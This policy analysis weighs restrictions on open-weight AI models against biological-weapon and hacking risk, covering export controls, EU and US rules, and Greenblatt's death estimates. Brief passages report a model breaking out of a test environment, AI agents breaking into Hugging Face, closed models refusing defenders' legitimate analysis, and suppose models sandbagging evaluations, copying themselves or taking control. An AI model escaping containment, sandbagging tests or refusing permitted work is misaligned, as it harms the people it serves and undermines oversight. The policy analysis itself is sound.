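The evidence of danger was strongest for hacking. American and British government testers jointly examined K3 and published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights came out. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that K3 broke out of a British testing environment but did not go on to attack other companies' websites. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike as saying that hackers had used a DeepSeek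 model against organisations in 14 countries.

The published joint assessment did not cover biology, so it gave officials no evidence about whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon. That is a serious omission for anyone who wants to justify a restriction by pandemic risk. A ban might reduce American dependence on China, but pandemic risk is a reason for a ban only if the ban would make a pandemic less likely.

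### What the signatories and Amodei claimed

The signatories argued that open models let companies, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without paying the highest prices, keep control of their own data, and avoid depending on one supplier. They conceded that developers can't control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought relying on a few closed models was dangerous too, because someone could steal the weights, or the models could fail in ways that outsiders can't see. They also argued that open models allow many more people to find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

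Some evidence supports that last claim. *Deep Ignorance* could publish its models for others to attack, and outside researchers can test K3 in ways that would require Anthropic's permission for Claude. However, a safeguard invented after a release doesn't change copies that attackers have already downloaded.

The signatories drew their examples of defence from computer security and did not mention biological weapons. Their argument works fairly well for software. A company can use an open model to find a flaw in its software, then repair it and send the repair to every customer within days, but biology has no equally quick repair.

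In a reply that Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights, and his second was misuse for hacking or biological attacks.

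He proposed three measures instead of a ban:

- keeping powerful chips and the equipment to make them out of China
- stopping industrial-scale distillation
- testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release

Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests. Amodei said testing should establish whether open models pose an extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentioned removable modules, which AE Studio and Anthropic have researched, as one promising method.

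Neither side therefore wanted a ban in July, and both wanted targeted measures against improper distillation. They disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. The signatories asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They could accept Amodei's proposal if a test result counts as demonstrating a harm. But if only an actual attack counts, their standard is unsuitable for pandemics, because a government would have to wait for an attack before acting.

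### Whether attack is faster than defence

Amodei disputed the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that capable models may let people use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons, while defence takes years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as an example of such a defence.

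The history of those vaccines supports part of his argument. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Authorised Western vaccines first reached people outside trials that December, and took much longer to reach most of the world. Almost all the time went on trials, manufacturing and delivery. A better model could have saved only a few days of design work, though it might have helped a little with planning the rest. The "only one step" objection therefore applies to defence as well.

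But attackers also have to complete slow physical steps. Most novices in the Cambridge trial failed even with a laboratory and materials provided, and gene synthesis screening is meant to make the materials harder to get. Amodei's fear depends on future models being much better at guiding laboratory work than those of mid-2025. He presented it as a worry that tests should settle, and he didn't estimate how likely the outcome was or when it might happen.

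Defenders can also prepare before an attack, without knowing which virus will come, by stockpiling masks, improving air filtration in buildings and building spare vaccine factories. These measures reduce the asymmetry, but they take a long time. If a programme needs five years and a restriction delays a dangerous open model by four months, the delay covers only a fifteenth of the time needed.

The asymmetry is therefore a weaker argument for a short delay than it first appears. It is a strong argument for starting to build defences now, and for a longer restriction if governments could maintain one. It also doesn't show that defenders need open weights, since a vaccine developer could use a closed model if the company behind it gave verified scientists full answers.

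### The charge of commercial interest

When the letter first appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the three most prominent companies that had not signed it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, stood to gain most from a crackdown. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei accepted that a ban would shield American AI companies but said this had never been his goal.

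The signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out computers, Meta publishes its own models, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back companies that build on open models. Amodei's alternatives would also help Anthropic commercially, since chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow its Chinese rivals.

Commercial self-interest explains OpenAI's and Google's decisions to sign the letter less easily, because a ban would also have protected their closed models. But both companies publish some open models, and adding a name to a popular letter is easy, so their signatures don't prove much about their motives either.

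Commercial interest is a good reason to distrust a claim that outsiders cannot check, but it doesn't make the claim false. Amodei's statement that a ban on use would leave attackers unaffected went against the interest his critics attributed to him, and anyone can see why it is true. His fear about biological risk and the signatories' confidence in openness both need independent testing.

### What a ban could reach

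A ban on use deters people who obey American law and have something to lose by breaking it. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in October, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. In November, officials discussed an even milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb publicly disclose that they use Chinese models. Neither measure would affect someone who has a copy of K3 and no government contract.

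Sanctions on Moonshot could go further by stopping American websites from distributing K3 and American cloud companies from running it. This might matter more than it would for a small model. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up half a byte, a common form of compression, the file is about 1.4 terabytes:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes

No ordinary computer can hold that much in its working memory, so most individuals would have to rent specialised machines, and the rental company could check their identity. But an attacker could rent from a foreign company or choose a smaller open model. Identity checks at American data centres, which Dean Ball suggested in 2024, might preserve more oversight than driving these customers abroad.

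An American ban on publishing weights would bind only American developers. NDTV lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam among the American models. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are in China, and Mistral is in France. The strongest open models of July 2026 were Chinese, so the ban would not have covered them.

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), as of mid-October the United States had not put any of the Chinese companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for distillation.

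### What export controls can reach

Export controls can be very effective against a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Khawam, Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Anthropic could comply because it still controlled the weights. If it had published them in May, the same order would have achieved almost nothing.

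Once the weights are public, controls can restrict only what developers need for their next model, most importantly computing power. On 16 November the administration announced limits on remote access to advanced American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The rule took effect three days later and covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. On 1 December the Commerce Department explained that some operators already providing this service must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

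VOA reports early signs of an effect. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, was late, and one source thought the rule might push it into 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. These predictions come from unnamed people who may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the harm. But if they are right, the rule could delay Chinese open models longer than any American review of a finished model would.

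The effect on biological risk is less certain. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, and Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether those chips can support long training runs. Some specialised biological models need so little computing power that the rule hardly affects them. American developers can also keep publishing, and if Meta or Nvidia released a model that matched the delayed Chinese one, an attacker could download that instead. A chip control lengthens the lag between open and closed models only while every capable open developer lacks computing power or chooses to wait.

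Chip controls also slow medical research and everything else a Chinese model might be used for, whether or not the model is dangerous. They would be a very blunt response if their only purpose were to prevent biological weapons. But the government's main reason for them is strategic competition with China, so most of the arguments for or against them are not about biological weapons.

### China's own export controls

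The Chinese government can reach developers that Washington cannot. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train
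- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten, on any of several measures

K3 has enough parameters to qualify. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, since the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

The draft has important exceptions that could limit how much these conditions slow open releases. It would not cover models that are already public, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) notes. The government also plans automatic licences for some open-source releases, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish before the final rules appear.

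A temporary requirement to register certain exports took effect immediately, although Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that its scope remains unsettled. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed registration within a week and received permission for open-source release, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Soon afterwards, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro with some hacking ability removed.

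The proposed bans cover AI for attacking critical computer systems and models trained on the most sensitive Chinese data. None of those Akin lists concerns biological weapons. Developers have become more careful about hacking, however. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model, and that Alibaba announced its newest flagship without publishing the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be good enough at biology to do harm.

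As of early December, the export list was still a proposal. If Beijing adopts it and restricts licences strictly, it could do more than any American ban to keep powerful Chinese weights off the internet. If automatic licences become routine, the government will mostly just learn who is publishing which models.

### The advice to monitor in 2024

Conditions on release are a middle course between a ban and unrestricted release. The American government considered them in 2024, after President Biden asked the NTIA to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The agency published its advice on 30 July, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the open model whose biological guidance Brent and McKelvey later judged accurate.

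The NTIA recommended monitoring open weights rather than restricting them. The government would repeatedly gather evidence about what models can do, compare it with thresholds agreed in advance, and act if a model crossed them. It could restrict access to the weights or take other measures to reduce the risk.

This was reasonable advice for the models of 2024, but it required officials to keep testing and to agree on thresholds before they were needed. Neither has happened reliably for biology. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. CAISI now tests some open models, but its published assessment of K3, conducted with the British testers, covered only hacking.

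The administration's voluntary review leaves a wider gap in monitoring, which is a milder alternative to restriction only if someone carries it out. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the review exempts American open models and applies only to closed models with leading hacking ability. Even for those models, it isn't designed to detect biological danger.

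### How the EU treats open models

The European Union already attaches conditions to open models. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely.

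The exemption does not apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. The Act's preamble lists help with biological weapons among the risks that developers should consider.

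The developer of such a model must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and other security threats

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

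The European rules are much milder than a ban, because small open developers keep most of their freedom and large ones may still publish their models. The rules also apply to foreign companies that supply models in Europe. Training the largest Chinese models has taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold, so at least some of them should face the full duties.

Training compute is a poor measure of biological danger, however. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of processor time. If each processor averaged 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total was:

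2.1 million × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the European threshold, yet OpenAI's altered version scored close to o3 on biology tests. A company can also keep a model below the threshold by training it efficiently or by distilling a stronger model. The threshold is better for deciding which models to test than for judging which are dangerous, and the Commission's power to designate smaller models is an important addition to it.

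The Act's other weakness is that a developer does not need the Commission's approval before publishing weights, and an order to withdraw them afterwards would affect European websites and businesses but not private copies. The duty to assess and reduce risk is most useful before release, but whether it prevents anything depends on how seriously developers take it and whether they expect the Commission to check.

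### American proposals for conditions

Several 2026 proposals would take the United States beyond voluntary testing. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would depend on a model's capabilities and include evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws and create a power to block unsafe models.

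Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

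This table sets Anthropic's bill beside the main alternatives.

| Measure | Models covered | Biological weapons | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, August 2026 | Closed American models with leading hacking ability | Not covered | None, because testing is voluntary |
| American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026 | Powerful models that the Commerce Department would define | Covered | Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations first |
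| Anthropic's draft bill, reported in October 2026 | The most powerful models | Covered | A judge could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk |
| EU AI Act, in force | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Covered | The Commission could restrict or withdraw a model |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Models that meet any of three conditions on computing, size or rank | Not among the bans that Akin lists | Developers would need a licence, automatic for some open releases |

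All of these sort models into at least two tiers and leave most developers alone, which supports the case that they are proportionate. They differ most in how they would handle a mistake. Under Anthropic's bill, a judge needs evidence of an imminent risk to order a suspension. That standard suits a closed model, which the company can switch off when the evidence appears. An open model might become dangerous a year after release, once people have found better ways to train and use it, and by then a suspension would come too late. A standard for open weights would have to cover what people could foreseeably do with the model later, even if no attack is imminent.

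Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. The American AI Security Act comes closer to what an open release needs because the review happens before publication. But the developer can publish if the government misses its deadline, so an agency without enough biologists could let a dangerous open model through by being slow, and nobody could correct the error.

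Under a tiered rule, officials also have to decide which models to examine closely. Capability is a better criterion than computing power, but officials can't know a model's capability until someone has tested it. They could use computing power to select models for a cheap written test, then require longer tests of altered versions of the models that score highest. They could use RAND's evaluation standards, which most open developers do not meet, for part of the second stage. Only a handful of developers would then have to do the expensive work. This process might still miss a small model with unusual biological training, so officials would also need the power to require tests of such a model.

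### Testing K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot had in effect staged K3's release by offering the model only through its own service for 11 days before allowing downloads. Government testers completed a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability in that time, so they might also have been able to complete a set of written biology tests.

They could not have done all the testing an open release requires. A laboratory trial takes months, and a proper test of what people can do with the altered model requires the weights, which Moonshot would have had to give them. Washington had no power to make Moonshot wait for the results. A bad result would have been useful mainly if Moonshot or the Chinese government had been willing to act on it.

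Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. The Chinese draft rules and Zhou Zhou's review of American policy both suggest that the two governments are more interested in protecting their technology from each other than in cooperating. But if China adopts its licensing plan, its officials could add a requirement for a biological test before a developer publishes weights. They could do this without giving up open models or sharing their most sensitive technology with the United States.

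## Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of deaths and the benefits of open release

Officials could use a biological test to find out what a model can do, but they would still have to decide how much danger to accept in return for the benefits of publishing it. In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the most explicit public attempt to weigh the danger against the benefits, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. He estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He nevertheless advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against such releases.

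Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is "in expectation", which means it is an average over many years in which nobody would die and rare years in which millions would.

### How he reaches 100,000

Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He guesses that these open models would raise the chance of a pandemic like it by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". At exactly 0.1%, the average is:

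30 million × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

That is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000 with COVID-sized pandemics alone, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year. Greenblatt doesn't itemise the difference, but he says the average could be higher because some pandemics could be much worse than COVID and one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do. These possibilities have the least evidence behind them.

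Greenblatt compares a world with such open models to one with only closed models that have good safeguards. The 100,000 deaths are therefore the combined effect of all these open models, and a second release would add far fewer than the first. The estimate also applies only to models above a certain level of ability. When he wrote, Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that level, and Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 had reached a comparable one. Novices in the Cambridge trial could use both models and got little clear benefit.

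Greenblatt calls the figure quite uncertain and thinks it depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are. He understood that experts had similar estimates and told a commenter that more formal models existed but were not yet public.

Two such studies have since come out. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled attacks by individuals and very small groups. He assumed that AI would help about 10% more science graduates make a dangerous virus and would help with planning the attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts, who estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people.

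| Estimate | What AI can do | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Open models help amateurs significantly | Rises by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points | About 100,000 |
| Righetti | AI coaches people in the laboratory and in planning | Rises from 0.15% to 1.0% | About 12,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (median expert) | AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | Rises from 0.3% to 1.5% | Not estimated |

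Righetti's figure is much lower than Greenblatt's partly because it is a median, the middle result of many simulations, rather than an average. His median is about 14,000 deaths a year with AI help, compared with 2,000 without it, and his 90% range with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000. When a range is this lopsided, a few terrible outcomes pull the average far above the median. If the simulations follow a lognormal curve, a common lopsided shape, the averages are about four times the medians, and AI help adds roughly 50,000 deaths a year. That is half of Greenblatt's number, and it leaves out larger groups and states.

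The agreement shouldn't inspire much confidence, because everyone is relying on similar judgements. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the results of the Cambridge trial, those who answered again lowered their median only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

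Forecasters have also been wrong in both directions. Most experts in the earlier survey thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030, although o3 could already do it. The later group expected models to help novices in the laboratory much more than they did.

### Are there enough attackers?

Commenters on Greenblatt's post disagreed over whether his estimate of deaths was too high or too low. One recalled a contest in which the security writer Bruce Schneier asked for ways that terrorists could do great damage with few resources. Readers sent in plenty of ideas that needed no biology, yet terrorists don't seem to carry out such attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most people with the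 training evidently don't want to use it this way.

Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of attackers substantially reduces the risk. But he said it is hard to be confident that no one would make a slightly competent attempt, and that a few such attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his.

Righetti's figures support this reply. He assumes that about one attack in five would start an epidemic, so a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic implies a 5% yearly chance of an attack, or one every 20 years on average. At that rate, the world would look almost free of bioterrorism, as it does now, so the historical record can neither refute nor confirm Greenblatt's estimate.

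Another commenter thought 0.1% seemed too low. Vasco Grilo calculated that, at the average death rate from 1900 to 2023, epidemics would kill about 2.36 million people a year in today's population. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths would add 4.2% to that. Grilo said he had little idea whether this was too much or too little.

### The benefit he sets against the deaths

Greenblatt doesn't think the ordinary benefits of open models would justify so many deaths. He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which includes the economic damage of a pandemic, and so puts the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that loss, open release would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models only through a closed service, and he doubts that it would.

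Greenblatt changes his mind because open models might reduce a larger danger. He thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will eventually take control from people, and he expects such takeovers and other AI disasters to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open models might help by letting safety researchers outside the AI companies retrain a model however they like, study one that doesn't refuse requests, and examine the calculations inside it. He also thinks open models make the public more aware of what AI can do. They might speed up the development of more dangerous AI too, but on balance he thinks the benefit probably outweighs the deaths.

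Kapoor and colleagues left takeover out of their analysis because they considered it speculative. Someone who agrees with them but accepts Greenblatt's other figures should, unlike him, oppose these releases. His case would also weaken if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, or if governments and companies were likely to handle later dangers competently.

Greenblatt calls the deaths a "large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and refuses to campaign for publishing such models. He wants companies to test models for biological danger, keep their safety promises, and remove virology from open models' training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by half or two thirds. He thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability.

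The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were similarly hopeful about precautions. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make a dangerous virus, but at 0.4% if governments also required closed weights and DNA screening and companies protected their models against jailbreaks. The 0.4% combines all these measures, so a government can't use it to work out how much closed weights would contribute.

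### How small a benefit would be enough

A simple calculation shows why the danger of takeover can dominate the argument. Greenblatt doesn't do this calculation himself. Suppose his 100,000 deaths a year continue for three years, until much stronger models make these ones irrelevant. The total is 300,000 deaths. As a share of 8 billion people, that is:

300,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000375, or about 0.004%

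If the releases lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.004 percentage points (about 1 in 27,000), they would prevent as many deaths on average as they caused. With Righetti's figure of 12,000 deaths a year, the break-even point would be about 0.0005 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is several per cent, and that outside research matters at all, may find such a reduction easy to believe.

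But no experiment could detect a change of 0.004 points, or even show whether the releases raised or lowered the risk. Suppose someone is 70% sure that they lower it by 0.01 points and thinks there is a 30% chance that they raise it by the same amount. The average effect is:

0.7 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.004 points

The releases just break even. If the person is only 55% sure, the average benefit falls to 0.001 points, a quarter of the break-even amount. Whether 300,000 deaths are acceptable therefore depends on a small difference in confidence about something nobody can measure.

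The same reasoning would excuse almost any harmful project whose supporters claimed that it slightly reduced the risk of extinction. It also implies that someone else may accept deaths on behalf of the people who would die. Greenblatt partly shares this worry. He says that a company publishing such a model would be acting aggressively and unilaterally unless an impartial, legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

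Risk analysts have long argued about whether to put numbers on terrorism. Righetti notes that two scholars reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism using similar models, but he still thinks numbers help because they show which assumptions people disagree about. That is a good reason to publish Greenblatt's estimate, but a poor reason to let a 0.004-point effect settle the matter. Leaving the effect out, however, amounts to assuming that open release has no influence on whether people keep control of AI.

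### Do safety researchers use the large models?

One of Greenblatt's commenters thought he had overestimated the benefit. The commenter had found little evidence that safety researchers used the full versions of DeepSeek's large models, R1 and V3. Researchers mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If so, a government could restrict only the largest open models and keep most of the research. Small models would probably become dangerous later than large ones, and their developers would lose less business by filtering out biology, because customers who wanted a general-purpose model would already be using a large one.

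Commenters in the thread expected researchers to use larger models as the software for studying them improved, and pointed out that some already used a 70-billion-parameter model. One commenter still thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter for safety. This objection is strong because Greenblatt's argument needs evidence that *powerful* open models help safety researchers, and showing that they use open models in general isn't enough.

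Other commenters described ways open release could increase the larger danger. Pandemics might make governments more reactive just when they needed to make careful decisions about AI. A country such as North Korea, which probably couldn't build a leading model, might retrain one that somebody else had published. A model could also deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, so that the developer published it without knowing what it could do. Copies might then operate outside anyone's control. All of these risks, and much of the benefit of open release, are speculative.

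Greenblatt would change his view at higher levels of capability. He thinks open weights will probably be bad once models can make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves to new computers and keep themselves running without human help. He is less certain about models that greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thinks releasing those would probably be harmful too. In *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, one contributor argues for stopping at some point because nobody can consistently apply protections against AI takeover once copies of a very advanced model are everywhere. Open models capable enough to be most useful for studying takeover could therefore be too dangerous to release.

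### What ordinary users gain

Most people who want open models have more immediate reasons. Kapoor and colleagues argue that openness lets more people, not just a few companies, decide what a model should and shouldn't do. Developers can adapt a model to a neglected language or train it on confidential records. Scientists can run studies that a closed model's safeguards would interfere with. One team simulating online behavior used unfiltered models because real people post abuse.

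Kapoor and colleagues also expect more competition among businesses that build products on these models, and less danger of the same fault affecting all of them. They compare that danger with Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that affected many computers because so many relied on the same chip designs. But they think these benefits have limits. Many scientific questions require the training data, which most developers keep private. Developers of open models also see less of how people use their products, so they may improve them more slowly. Training remains expensive, and Kapoor and colleagues estimate that Llama 2 would have cost about $6 million to train at rental prices. Open weights also do nothing to reduce the power of the few companies that sell the chips.

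Even OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, told the NTIA that published weights had helped academics study how models work and let people run them on their own devices. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that an open model is the only kind a user can truly own. A company can change a closed model or limit what customers do with it. He thinks this control could determine how free people are if they come to depend on AI for most of their work.

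The best practical example comes from computer security. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading closed models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in hours a job that would usually have taken days. They ran it on the company's own computers, so none of the stolen credentials in the records had to leave the company.

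Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that refused much of the work. OpenAI had by then disclosed that the attacking agents ran on its own models, including one it had not yet released. In this case, closed models carried out the attack and an open one helped the defenders.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on closed ones. A better system of access might have solved most of the problem. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme for trusted customers, and quotes an analyst who wanted companies to control who gets which abilities rather than abandon safeguards. But such programmes help only customers who join before they need them, and those customers still have to send their data to the AI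 company.

A closed model could likewise refuse to answer a public health laboratory's questions about a virus during an outbreak. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open models can help in an emergency, but nobody has shown that their total benefits reach the 0.1% to 1% of economic output that Greenblatt's calculation requires.

### Three ways to decide

One way to decide is by expected value, which means adding up every effect, weighted by its probability, and choosing the option with the best total. The result here depends on the estimate of deaths and on which benefits are counted. Greenblatt would judge open release harmful given his own estimate of deaths and only the ordinary benefits. If the extra deaths were 12,000 a year instead, the loss by the same method would be $12 billion to $120 billion, or very roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of world output. Open models might well be worth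 that much. If open release also slightly reduced the danger of takeover, it would have the better total even at Greenblatt's higher estimate of deaths.

A precautionary rule relies less on such guesses. Under it, a developer should not risk a very large, irreversible harm until there is good evidence that the risk is low. This favours withholding a dangerous model, since nobody can undo a release. One of Greenblatt's commenters gave the example of Grok 3, a closed model that gave users recipes for chemical weapons. Its developer, xAI, could change the model's behaviour, which it could not have done for copies that people had already downloaded.

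But losing control of AI would also be irreversible, so someone who thinks outside research reduces that danger could use the same precautionary rule to oppose a ban. People would have to agree on which disaster to guard against before the rule could give a clear answer.

Supporters of open models usually put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a "strong prior favoring open source" because publishing software has driven technical progress for decades. A commenter on Greenblatt's post added that the American government tried to control encryption as if it were a weapon, and that the public is better off because it failed. With the burden of proof placed there, the Cambridge trial isn't enough to justify restricting models like those of 2025. Yet *Some thoughts on open-source AI* also predicts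 that attack will far outpace defence in the long run, so people who start with a strong preference for openness may eventually give it up.

Alexander is neutral on open weights and would wait for a small disaster before restricting them. Most recorded biological attacks by people outside governments killed nobody. He reasons that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects that the first AI-assisted attack to kill even two people would make the government panic and ban open weights. He thinks fighting for a ban earlier would use up political support and fail.

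The strongest objection, as he says himself, is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no small disaster first. Righetti's figures make this worry more concrete. If there is a 5% chance of a serious attempt each year, the chance of three years without one is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

Open models could improve a great deal in those three years. Alexander replies that AI would make attacks more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking will probably alarm people first. He may be right about smaller attacks, which are more common than the ones Righetti modelled. But a ban after the first deaths would leave every published model in circulation, so waiting works only if the government acts before someone publishes a much more dangerous one.

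This table applies the three rules to models that can significantly help amateurs.

| Rule | Equally capable open models already exist | The model is far ahead of all other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Usually publish, because withholding prevents few deaths | Depends on the estimate of deaths and whether release makes a takeover less likely |
| Precaution against a pandemic | Little reason to withhold | Withhold until there is good evidence that the risk is low |
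| Burden of proof on whoever restricts | Publish | Publish unless someone shows that it would cause serious harm |

People who use different rules can therefore agree about most releases but disagree about the rare model with a long lead. For that model, what they accept as proof may matter as much as which rule they use, because laboratory trials usually come too late and written tests can exaggerate the danger.
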